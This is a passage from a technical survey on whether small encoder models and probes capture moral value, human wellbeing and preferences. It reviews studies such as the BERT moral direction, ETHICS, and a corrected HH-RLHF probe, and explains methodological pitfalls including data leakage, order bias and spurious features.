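So plain English BERT, read this way, has almost no moral direction. MNLI contains no moral labels, and Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on it changes most of BERT's layers little, so the tuning probably exposed a distinction that pretraining had already produced. But MNLI includes many contradictions, and learning that "help" contradicts "harm" might itself separate good actions from bad ones. The Chinese result supports the pretraining explanation, since that encoder reached 0.70 without sentence tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also traces the separation between moral concepts to pretraining, though in large language models rather than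 small encoders.

### Moral or merely pleasant

Nearly every verb at the good end of the list is pleasant as well as good, and every verb at the bad end is both unpleasant and wrong. The good end includes "relax", "cuddle" and "dream", which have little to do with morality. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, explains that this is because the candidate verbs came from a search for words that occur in similar contexts to general positive and negative vocabulary. An axis fitted to such a list could measure moral judgment, pleasantness or a blend of the two, and would correlate with people's answers in all three cases.

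Telling these apart requires phrases whose moral value and pleasantness differ. One verb on the list fits, since apologizing is usually right but rarely enjoyable. Its score was close to neutral, as a blend would predict. A single verb is weak evidence, but *Value as Semantic Embedding*, a workshop paper, tested the same question directly on vectors from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It found moral value and pleasure "deeply entangled". Winning the lottery got a high moral score, and losing one's wallet got a low one. Both kinds of value were separable from an unrelated control attribute, so the axis captured something about value, though not moral value specifically.

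The sentence encoders that Hämmerl and colleagues tuned behave similarly to GPT-3.5, which is not an encoder. On film subtitles, the German encoder gave "Er schätzt mich" ("He values me") a score of 1.12, above the top of the nominal range, and gave the German for "I really miss him" 0.69. Both sentences express warmth, but neither describes anything a person could do rightly or wrongly.

Two further results from Schramowski and colleagues fit a pleasantness reading of the axis about as well as a moral one. In one, the axis picked the more acceptable of two similar statements in 84.16% of 966 pairs, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. The less acceptable statement in such pairs is usually also the more disturbing one. In the other, they used the axis to filter the output of GPT-2, a decoder, by discarding candidate words that would take the text below a set score.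 They gave GPT-2 prompts that were already toxic and generated ten continuations of each. With the threshold at 0, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. But the toxicity measure detects rude and disrespectful language, which a filter for unpleasantness would also remove. With a stricter threshold, the filtered GPT-2 completed "it was someone being an" with "angel in my life", which made the text more pleasant but not more ethical.

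Some evidence suggests that moral judgments in language models don't reduce to positive and negative tone. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, studied chat models, mostly decoders with public weights. They wrote sentences that combined a good or bad deed with an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked the models how much the object was worth. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the deed but only 0.24 with the price of the object. Positive and negative sentiment didn't explain the link between moral and economic ratings. Reversing the moral component of the hidden states while the models gave their ratings made ratings of both price and grammar more accurate, so the models had been relying on that component in judgments where it was irrelevant. Nobody has done the equivalent for BERT's moral axis.

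For an encoder reward model, the difference between a correct reply and a pleasant one matters most with refusals. Cheerful instructions for stalking an ex-partner may be more pleasant to read than a refusal, even though the refusal is correct. If pleasantness is the most accessible distinction in the encoder, light fine-tuning could tie the score to pleasantness, and the model would still rank most pairs correctly.

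### Negation and single words

Hämmerl and colleagues also looked for sentences on which the axis fails. They took subtitles that exist in two languages, found the translated pairs with the largest differences in score, and read 500 of them for each combination of encoders and languages. Because they deliberately selected the worst cases, the sample shows what kinds of error occur but not how often.

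Many errors came from individual words. The English encoder gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score of 0.19, probably because "like you" usually occurs in friendly sentences. A multilingual encoder, XLM-R, gave the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, perhaps because "Gift" looks like the English word "gift". It also gave "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") a score of 0.90, for no obvious reason.

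Negation was a recurring problem, which Schramowski and colleagues had also noticed. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier tests in which similarity measures based on BERT and Sentence-BERT gave fairly high scores to a sentence and its negation. Because the moral axis m has length 1, the raw scores of two phrases can't differ by more than the distance between their vectors, so adding "not" barely changes a phrase's score if it barely changes the vector.

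Hämmerl and colleagues ran into this problem when they used encoders to score the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how much they care about matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty. They had to remove "not" and "never" from two statements and reverse the signs of the scores. They also reworded statements that condemned something but scored low because of the words for what they condemned. Even then, none of the encoders matched the average answers of people in any of the countries they compared. The high correlations for Arabic and Chinese in the table above don't show that those encoders reflect Arabic or Chinese norms, because every row uses the same crowdworkers' answers to English questions.

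A reply that explains why torture is wrong shares much of its vocabulary with one that recommends it, so an axis like this could place the two close together. Fine-tuning might remove this limitation. In one test described in the 2023 review, BERT handled negated sentences correctly after fine-tuning on a task about negation. Fine-tuning on preference pairs might have the same effect, provided that the preference depends on negation in enough of them.

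### A utility model trained on pairs

The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, comes closer to preference training. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, covering justice, duties, virtues, commonsense morality and utilitarianism. The utilitarian part has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, from a typical American's point of view. Seven other workers re-ranked them, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept the pairs where a majority agreed with the original order.

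In one pair, a person eats either an apple or a Tide pod (a capsule of laundry detergent) "since it looked tasty and sweet, but it was sour". The sentences differ only in the thing eaten, so an encoder can't use length or tone to compare them. It has to represent that swallowing detergent is much worse than swallowing a sour apple.

The encoder reads each scenario separately and gives it a utility. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss with utilities in place of rewards, so the fine-tuned encoder is a reward model for pleasantness. Its task is fairly easy because the scenarios are at most 64 tokens long and there is no prompt to consider. The utilities measure wellbeing, which can differ from moral judgment. For example, getting away with a theft could be very pleasant for the thief.

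Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders and compared them with a simple model that averages word vectors and so ignores word order. They also tested GPT-3, a much larger decoder, without fine-tuning, by showing it a few example ratings. The figures are the percentage of pairs each model put in the right order.

| Model | Normal test | Hard test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
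| Word averaging | 67.9 | 42.6 | 25.3 |
| BERT-base | 73.4 | 44.9 | 28.5 |
| BERT-large | 74.6 | 49.1 | 25.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 | 16.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3, not fine-tuned | 73.7 | 64.8 | 8.9 |

On the normal test, word averaging closes nearly three quarters of the gap between guessing and BERT-large. Some of that is legitimate, because "Tide pod" and "cancer" are informative words. But it also means that a model needs only a little beyond vocabulary to score 74.6%.

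### What the hard test measures

The hard test is an attempt to remove spurious cues, which are features that correlate with the label in a particular dataset but aren't what the label is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 80% of the examples, measured their loss on the other 20%, and repeated this with five different splits. The examples with the highest average loss became the hard test. If a cue helps on most pairs, the pairs where it misleads should have a high loss and end up in this set.

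BERT-large does no better than guessing on these pairs, but this doesn't show that its 74.6% came entirely from spurious cues. A pair can also have a high loss because it is difficult for everyone or because its label is wrong. The normal test came from the examples left after the hardest were removed, so it is easier than a random sample, which also widens the gap between the two scores. And since a small BERT helped to choose the pairs, a larger BERT trained on the same data will tend to fail on them because it makes similar mistakes. Scores below 50%, like BERT-base's 44.9%, are partly a result of this selection.

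Comparison with GPT-3 can help separate these effects. GPT-3 had not trained on the ETHICS pairs, so it had little chance to learn cues peculiar to them, but it still dropped by 8.9 points. Perhaps that much of the gap reflects difficulty and bad labels. BERT-large dropped by 16.6 points more than GPT-3, which would reflect learned cues and mistakes that it shares with the small BERT. The estimate is crude because a pair that is difficult for one network may be easy for another.

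The comparison between BERT-large and RoBERTa-large is more informative. The two have the same architecture and were trained on the same ETHICS pairs, but RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much data. The filtering used small versions of both, so shared mistakes should have hurt both. RoBERTa-large scored 4.9 points higher on the normal test and 13.8 points higher on the hard one. Better pretraining seems to have given fine-tuning more robust representations to use, and the gain on the normal test was only about a third of the gain on the hard one. A developer who chooses an encoder for a reward model by its accuracy on ordinary pairs could easily miss a difference like this.

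Even RoBERTa-large's utilities depend on things that shouldn't matter. It gave "My cup is half full" 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this implies an 87% probability that people would prefer the first, though the cup is the same. It gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2 and winning $101,101 only 11.5, which implies a 98% probability that people would prefer the smaller prize. It also rated seeing one starving child as worse than seeing many. In the commonsense part of ETHICS, BERT-base estimated a 55% probability that someone had acted wrongly in a sentence about advising "Lauren" to be sterilized, but 46% when the name was "Ruth". Pairwise accuracy on either test would reveal few such problems, because the pairs rarely isolate a name or a small change in an amount.

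### Reading wellbeing without fine-tuning

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested how much a model represents about human wellbeing without being fine-tuned on it. They ran the ETHICS scenarios through 14 models, took one vector per scenario from the last layer, rescaled each dimension to have the same variance across scenarios, and applied PCA. They fitted a classifier on the resulting components to predict which of two scenarios people had found more pleasant.

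With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the first component alone ordered 73.9% of the test pairs correctly. BERT-large fine-tuned on the whole training set scored 74.6%. With about 5,000 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.6 points, so the two scores are practically equal. With 300 components, the best result was 81.84%, about the same as the fine-tuned ALBERT-xxlarge.

This comparison is less surprising than it looks, because ada-002 is newer than BERT and Freire and colleagues class it as autoregressive, meaning that it reads text from left to right as a decoder does. The result therefore doesn't show that an encoder's own first component can match fine-tuning of the same encoder. The 73.9% also comes from one favourable setup among many, as they tried five prompts and two ways of comparing scenarios for each model. It was measured on the normal test, where averaging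 word vectors already gets 67.9%. A hard-test score for the same component would be much better evidence of whether it tracks wellbeing or vocabulary.

The method also used more supervision than "without fine-tuning" suggests. PCA doesn't identify which end of a component is pleasant, so the classifier used labels to determine that and to set a threshold. With 300 components, it learned 300 weights from the labels, which makes it an ordinary linear probe on compressed vectors. Freire and colleagues add that the dataset is itself a form of supervision. It was built to isolate pleasantness, so pleasantness is likely to be one of the main ways the scenarios differ, much as goodness is in a list of verbs like "hug" and "murder". The next table compares the labels each method used.

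| Method | Labels used in fitting | Supervision through selection |
|---|---|---|
| Moral direction | None about morality, though Sentence-BERT had trained on labelled sentence pairs | 48 verbs from the two extremes, placed in questions about what is acceptable |
| Fine-tuned utility model | About 14,000 ranked pairs, used to update the encoder | Scenarios written to differ in pleasantness |
| First principal component | The same rankings, used only for direction and threshold | The same scenarios |
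| 300 principal components | The same rankings, used to fit 300 weights | The same scenarios |

In 2023, Rodionov and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached 88% on ETHICS with careful prompting and no fine-tuning. Freire and colleagues, who cite this result, had already stopped their own experiments by then. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they explain that GPT-4 had made it even clearer that performance on ETHICS improves with scale. Chat models have advanced a great deal since, so 88% is best treated as a minimum for what they can now do. The dataset is no longer much of a challenge for frontier models, but it remains useful for comparing small encoders, because some differences between them appear only on the hard test.

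### Present but not prominent

Freire and colleagues also tested four sizes of DeBERTa-v3. With only a few components, they did little better than guessing. With the first component alone, larger versions sometimes did worse than smaller ones, but with 300 components, accuracy never fell as size increased in any of the model families.

DeBERTa may still contain information about wellbeing despite the poor result with few components, because PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, not by how useful they are. Suppose that 200 of a vector's 1,024 numbers rise and fall together with the topic of the text, and 5 others with its pleasantness. Rescaling gives each number a variance of 1, so the direction shared by the 200 has a variance of 200, and the direction shared by the 5 has a variance of 5. The first component would follow topic and order the pairs no better than chance,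 but a linear probe on the full vector could still read pleasantness perfectly.

The way Freire and colleagues read the vectors may also have put DeBERTa at a disadvantage. They used the first token's vector from the last layer, and pretraining alone doesn't make that vector a good summary of a sentence, as Devlin and colleagues warned about BERT. All the other models in the comparison had extra training to produce useful vectors for whole texts. English BERT went from −0.13 to 0.86 on the moral axis after that kind of training, so DeBERTa might well improve too.

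For light fine-tuning this is moderately encouraging. A reward head on a frozen encoder can use a direction with little variance, so failing the one-component test doesn't rule out a good reward model. But training may take longer to pick up a low-variance distinction, and the model could first come to rely on a more prominent feature that also predicts the labels, depending on which feature fine-tuning favors. A probe on the full vector, fitted at every layer of a frozen DeBERTa and scored on the hard pairs, would show whether the information is missing or just has little variance, and it would take very little compute.

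## A preference probe that fell from 95% to 64% after correction

Small mistakes in the setup of a probe can change its measured accuracy by tens of points. Kirin (2026), in *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested how well a small network could predict the choices in HH-RLHF from a frozen language model's hidden states. The first version, from April, reported 95.2% accuracy. A correction in July lowered the figure for the same small network to 63.9%.

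The frozen model is Ouro-2.6B, a decoder that passes text through the same layers four times. Each pass produces a hidden state of 2,048 numbers for every token. Kirin trained only an "evaluator" of about 5 million weights, which took the hidden states for both replies in a pair and returned one score. A positive score indicated a preference for the first reply.

The 95.2% accuracy was suspiciously high from the start. Kirin put the usual accuracy of reward models trained end to end on HH-RLHF at 72–75%, and disagreement among the labellers at 25–30%. Although the test labels were people's choices, Kirin explained the high figure in April by saying that the evaluator measured how consistently Ouro organised its own values, not how well it predicted those choices. Kirin withdrew the explanation in July, after follow-up work on the same model revealed the mistakes.

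| Method | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that reads both replies | 95.2% | 63.9% |
| Linear probe on the difference between replies | 84.5% | 56.5% |
| Linear probe on single replies | 21.75% | 54.2% |

Kirin tested the evaluator on 8,552 pairs and the corrected probes on 8,000, so each July figure has a sampling error of about half a point or less. The evaluator's lead of about seven points over the linear difference probe is therefore too large to be chance. Ouro's hidden states carry some information about which reply people chose, but much less than a tuned reward model uses.

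Length doesn't obviously explain these results, because the rejected replies were only slightly longer on average, at 169 tokens against 157 for the chosen ones. It could still contribute, because HH-RLHF mixes two kinds of judgment. Suppose the longer reply is preferred 60% of the time in one half of the dataset and 40% in the other. Always picking the longer reply would then be right only 50% of the time, but a network that could distinguish the halves could reach 60% by picking the longer reply in the first and the shorter reply in the second.

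Linear probes on other decoders do slightly better. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes on 500 labelled pairs, using Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The probes reached 57–62% on HH-RLHF and peaked above 75% on Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked the replies, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model.

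Galatolo and Beloucif argue that the HH-RLHF result is close to the ceiling, because annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. But that figure, from Bai and colleagues' paper, measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers on a small sample, and reward models exceed it, at 72–75%. Linear probes on frozen decoders, including Ouro, score roughly 10 to 18 points lower than those reward models.

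Galatolo and Beloucif found that accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, probed three other small decoders on a different preference dataset and found peaks somewhat before or after the middle. In July, a probe that scored single replies got 54.6% from the last of Ouro's four passes and 54.2% from all four together, so the earlier passes added little.

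### The preferred reply always came first

In the April test, the evaluator always received the chosen reply first. A network can score well on such a test by favouring whichever reply comes first. One of Kirin's early evaluators did this, giving every pair a score of about +13 and reaching 100% accuracy. When Kirin swapped the replies, the scores stayed positive, so Kirin changed the training to discourage this bias. But the test kept the fixed order, and the new evaluator still had a milder form of the bias.

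Scoring each pair in both orders separates the habit from the judgment. If s(A, B) is the score with reply A first, then

content = (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2

order = (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2

Suppose A is the chosen reply, and the evaluator returns 0.8 with A first and 1.8 with B first. The order part is 1.3 and the content part is −0.5. The negative content part means the evaluator ranks the rejected reply higher, but a test that always puts A first counts the pair as correct because 0.8 is positive.

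The real evaluator's order part averaged 1.26 and was typically 1.5 times as large as the content part. In the July audit, the evaluator was 94.8% accurate when the chosen reply came first and 19.5% accurate when the rejected reply came first. The content part had the right sign in 63.9% of pairs.

Kirin had swapped the replies in April and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders. Adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so this result couldn't reveal the offset, though it looked like good evidence that the evaluator was comparing content. An effective check is to score every test pair in both orders and report how often the content part of the score is right. A reward model that scores each reply separately doesn't need this check, because the order of the replies can't affect its scores.

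### Test rows made from training pairs

The linear probe went wrong for a different reason. For each pair, Kirin subtracted the rejected reply's hidden state from the chosen reply's to get a vector Δ, and labeled it 1. Kirin then added the negated vector, −Δ, as a second row labeled 0, which stops a probe from succeeding by always giving the same answer. Sinha and colleagues build their rows the same way, and the method is sound as long as both rows of a pair are in the training set or both are in the test set.

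Kirin split the rows at random, so many test rows were exact negatives of training rows. A linear probe without a constant term gives −Δ the negative of the score it gives Δ, so if it has memorized the answer for one, it also gets the other right.

A probe can easily memorize its training data when it has more weights than training pairs. The April probe trained on 1,000 examples, and Ouro's four states together have 8,192 numbers. Suppose a coin toss had decided which reply in each pair was "chosen", and 80% of the rows went into training. About 80% of the test rows would have their negative in the training data, and a probe that had memorized that data would get all of those right. It would also get about half of the remaining rows right by chance, for a total accuracy of about 90%.

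The same kind of split had the opposite effect on a probe that scored single replies. Its accuracy was 21.75%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. For about 74% of its test rows, the other reply to the same prompt was in the training data. The two replies share most of their words, so the probe probably gave the test reply the label it had memorized for the other one, which was always wrong. If it had got all of those rows wrong and 54% of the others right, it would have scored 14%, roughly in line with the actual result.

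Kirin had treated the below-chance score as the main finding, a sign that Ouro represents preference only as a relation between two replies. Keeping both replies in a pair on the same side of the split raised the single-reply probe to 54.2% and lowered the difference probe from 84.5% to 56.5%. The safeguard is to split the pairs before making any rows, then stop if any pair appears on both sides. Splitting by conversation would be stricter, since one conversation in HH-RLHF can supply pairs from several turns.

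### When truncation removes the reply

Kirin's mistakes mostly inflated accuracy. Truncation, a separate risk in any experiment with long conversations, would reduce it. If a conversation exceeds the token limit and the software cuts off the end, it removes some or all of the reply. The two texts in a pair differ only in their replies, so if the cut removes both replies entirely, the inputs become identical, Δ is zero, and no probe can do better than chance.

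If a quarter of the pairs lose their replies, a probe that is right on 62% of the rest will score only 59% overall. The pairs without replies also add nothing useful to training.

Researchers can detect this problem by counting the inputs that still contain their whole reply and the pairs that have become identical. Cutting the oldest turns of the conversation instead keeps the replies. The risk is greater for older encoders because BERT accepts only 512 tokens, half the limit that Kirin set for Ouro. Researchers also have little reason to suspect a bug when accuracy on noisy labels is modest.

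### What a difference probe cannot decide

Even a correct difference probe can't show that a network represents preference as a relation. If w is the probe's vector of weights, then

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

The right-hand side scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other. A linear probe could therefore do anything it does with the difference by scoring the replies separately. The probe's success is equally consistent with a network that represents the quality of each reply and with one that represents only comparisons.

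In July, Kirin still concluded that comparison worked better, because the difference probe beat the single-reply probe by 2.3 points. Much of this gap comes from how the two tests count successes. Suppose a probe gives the chosen and rejected replies scores of 5 and 4 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. It ranks both pairs correctly. But if it labels each reply as chosen or rejected using a single cutoff of 2.5, it gets only two of the four right, because scores also vary from prompt to prompt.

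When Kirin used the single-reply scores to rank the two replies in each pair, the scores' accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.5%. The difference probe still led by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.95). Both methods subtracted one linear score from another in this comparison, so the lead could only come from how training set the weights.

A real test of the relational claim needs a network that can do more than subtract one reply's score from another's. A nonlinear network that reads both replies at once could represent, for example, a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which subtraction can't. If it clearly beat an equally powerful network that scored replies separately, some of the information would be relational. The results so far show no such advantage. The corrected evaluator that reads both replies gets 63.9%, while Kirin's best nonlinear scorer of single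 replies got 65% in April, a figure the July audit did not re-examine.

The answer would matter little for a typical encoder reward model, which reads one reply at a time and so couldn't use purely relational information.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also get a high score by learning the task itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older network that also draws on the text before and after each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. No network could have learned these tags from language, so the probe has to memorize them. They defined

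selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy on real tags is thus much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

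Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower there (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe could rely more on memorising each word's usual tag. A harm probe could be more accurate on an encoder's lower layers for the same reason, by memorising which words usually appear in harmful replies.

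There is good reason not to treat selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% on GPT-2 to 35.8% on the random copy, and a larger probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. Control accuracy should have stayed about the same if it depended only on the probe, so it also depends on how easily words can be identified from the hidden states.

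Their own method, which prompts GPT-2 for the answer, makes the conflict clearer. It was the most accurate on real tags, and on the random network it barely beat always guessing the most common tag. Both results suggest it learns little by itself. Yet it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, because it also did well on the control task with the pretrained network.

Belinkov describes an objection to simple probes by Pimentel and colleagues, who argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a network holds. This is a fair point if the question is whether the information is there at all. But a reward head is linear, so for a frozen encoder it is more useful to ask how much information a linear probe can extract. Another proposed method measures how briefly the labels can be described using the hidden states.

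Control tasks are also hard to adapt to preferences. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, but it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences. A word appears many times, so a probe can memorize its random tag in training and use it again in the test. But most replies in HH-RLHF appear only once, so if each pair gets a random label, even a probe with unlimited memory will score 50% on new pairs. Selectivity then adds no information beyond the accuracy itself.

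For sentences, Belinkov recommends control datasets in which the probed property never varies. For a reward model, this could mean training one encoder on ordinary pairs and another on pairs matched for length, then probing both for length. If the probes predict length equally well, the first probe's success is no evidence that preference training made its encoder rely on length.

### Why a good probe still uses correlated features

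A probe can use length even when harm alone predicts every label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use features other than its target concept even in very favourable conditions. They assumed that some coordinates of the hidden state carry only the concept and separate the labels perfectly, while the other coordinates carry other features. If those other features also separate the labels for the examples closest to the decision boundary, a max-margin probe will give them some weight.

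A max-margin probe is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training example. With separable data, ordinary logistic training also approaches this solution if it runs long enough.

If the chosen reply in a single preference pair is safer by 1 and longer by 3, the pair's two rows are (1, 3), labelled positive, and (−1, −3), labelled negative. The first coordinate, safety, is the concept. A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only that coordinate and classifies both rows correctly, each at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Weights of (0.1, 0.3) put the rows at a distance of √10, or about 3.2, so the max-margin probe has those weights instead.

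If the chosen reply in a new pair is safer by 1 but shorter by 1, the row is (1, −1) and the probe's score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.2. The probe therefore picks the less safe reply, even though safety predicted every training label. Adding this pair and its negative to the training data would change the max-margin weights to (1, 0), which would fix the problem completely. In realistic data, one such pair wouldn't be enough, but the example shows why a probe needs training pairs in which the features conflict.

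The proof doesn't apply directly to a probe that gets 56.5% on tens of thousands of pairs, since no linear boundary separates that data. The conclusion probably still holds, because a correlated feature improves accuracy on such data, which makes the probe even more likely to use it. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes that detect harmful requests also rely on phrasing and trigger words.

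The result also weakens a test of whether a score relies on a concept, in which researchers remove the probe's direction from the hidden states and see whether the score changes. In the example, removing the direction (0.1, 0.3) turns the row (1, 3) into (0, 0). A reward head that used only length would lose its whole score, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it relied on safety.

Kumar and colleagues found this with real text too. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and made sure the classifier didn't use negation words. They then repeatedly removed the directions that a probe for negation found. Whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the probe's data, the classifier ended up guessing at random. This kind of intervention is convincing only if the same procedure doesn't affect a classifier known not to use the concept.

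They suggest measuring the problem on the minority of examples where the usual correlation breaks:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy of the probe / accuracy of a clean probe|

The clean probe is trained on data in which the other feature stays constant. Suppose a harm probe gets 45% of the pairs right when the safer reply is shorter, and a clean probe, trained on replies of equal length, gets 60% of the same pairs right. The spuriousness is then (60 − 45) / 60, or 0.25.

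### Controls for a preference probe

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) starts from the premise that a probe will use anything that separates two sets of texts. The paper is about detecting test questions that leaked into a model's training data, but its two main controls also suit preference probes. One is a run with randomized labels, and the other is the best classifier one can build from surface differences alone.

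For preference pairs, a researcher should randomize the labels pair by pair, before making rows or choosing an order, and then repeat the whole procedure, including the training. Accuracy should fall to 50%. In the April setup it would have stayed high for both the evaluator and the linear probe, so this one run could have exposed both kinds of mistake. Shuffling the labels of individual rows would have missed the leak, because a row and its negative would no longer have matching labels.

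| What to report | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Number of pairs in both training and test data | Anything above zero |
| Accuracy with the replies in each order | A large gap between the two |
| Share of inputs that keep the whole reply | Many cut replies or identical pairs |
| Accuracy after randomizing labels by pair | Clearly different from 50% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that sees only length, formatting and word counts | Close to the probe's |
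| Accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network | Close to the probe's |
| Accuracy on pairs where the better reply looks worse | Below 50% |
| Separate accuracies for helpfulness and harmlessness | One of them near 50% |

The surface classifier's accuracy needs its own margin of error. Braun found one apparently significant result whose p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after accounting for uncertainty in the baseline. A two-point lead over the surface classifier on a few hundred pairs is therefore very weak evidence that a probe detects more than surface features.

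With 500 test pairs, each layer's accuracy has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the best of 24 layers could score several points too high by chance. To avoid this, researchers can choose the layer on one set of pairs, report its accuracy on another, and compare all layers on the same pairs.

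## How fine-tuning chooses between a surface cue and a deeper feature

A preference label usually fits several features at once. If the better reply in a pair is also longer, the label doesn't distinguish quality from length, and fine-tuning may tie the score to either. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) argue in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that the outcome depends on how easily the network can pick up each feature after pretraining and how often the fine-tuning data contradict the easier one.

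Fine-tuned BERT often relies on word overlap between sentences, even though probes can recover the relevant grammar from its hidden states. After fine-tuning on MNLI, for example, it predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labeled "entailment", but the other 10% were evidence against the rule that overlap means entailment.

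### Counterexamples and description length

Lovering and colleagues call the feature that determines the label the target, and the one that merely tends to accompany it the spurious feature. They measure the evidence against the spurious feature by how often it occurs without the target:

evidence = examples with the spurious feature but not the target / all training examples

At a rate of 0, the two features always occur together, and nothing in the data favours one over the other.

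They measure how easily a network can pick up a feature by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone yes-or-no labels for texts they already have. You send a small first block at one bit per label. You and the receiver then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, retraining on everything sent so far before each later block. A label to which the classifier gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions take few bits.

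Suppose there are 1,000 labels to encode. For one feature, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.95 after seeing 100 examples. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each and the other 900 take about 0.074 bits each, for a total of about 167 bits. For another feature, the classifier needs 500 examples to reach the same probability, and the total is about 537 bits. A probe's final accuracy would be the same for both features, but the first is much easier to learn.

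The prediction then depends on the ratio MDL(spurious) / MDL(target). When the ratio is above 1, the target is the easier feature, and the network should need few counterexamples to adopt it.

Lovering and colleagues computed MDL with a classifier that could change every weight in the network, so they were measuring how fast fine-tuning learns each feature in isolation. This makes it less surprising that the measure predicts what fine-tuning does when two features compete. A linear probe on a frozen layer might therefore rank the features differently. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) make the related point in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that a linear probe can understate how easy a property is to extract if a small nonlinear probe would learn it readily.

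### Number sequences and artificial grammar

The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2. The target feature ranged in difficulty from whether the sequence contained a 1 to whether its first and last numbers matched.

When the target was "contains a 1", the MDL ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors on the counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples. When the target was "first equals last", the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data. The MDL figures for the hard targets are rough. "First equals last" took about 398,000 bits, nearly twice the number needed to send the 200,000 labels without a classifier, because classifiers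 trained on the small early blocks overfitted.

In the second experiment, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets of English sentences from templates. The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, for instance by whether the verb agrees with its subject. The spurious features included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words. Each dataset started with 2,000 examples and no counterexamples, which they then added at rates from 0.1% to 50%. For each network, they recorded the lowest rate at which it solved the task almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99) and compared that rate with the MDL ratio.

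| Network | Type | Correlation between MDL ratio and counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | −0.74 |
| T5 | Encoder and decoder combined | −0.67 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | Older network | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | −0.50 |

The easier the target feature was relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples a network needed. When the target was the easier of the two, networks often used it even with no counterexamples in training. The two encoders show this pattern clearly, though with only 20 datasets, the gap between BERT and GPT-2 could be chance. BERT and T5 could also learn every target when it was the only useful feature, so their failures came from competition between features, not inability to learn the target.

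These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. They suggest first training a network on another task to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether fine-tuning uses that feature more. Their account does fit the results on the ETHICS hard test, where RoBERTa-large's better pretraining helped most on the pairs that misled BERT.

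### A weaker feature can win

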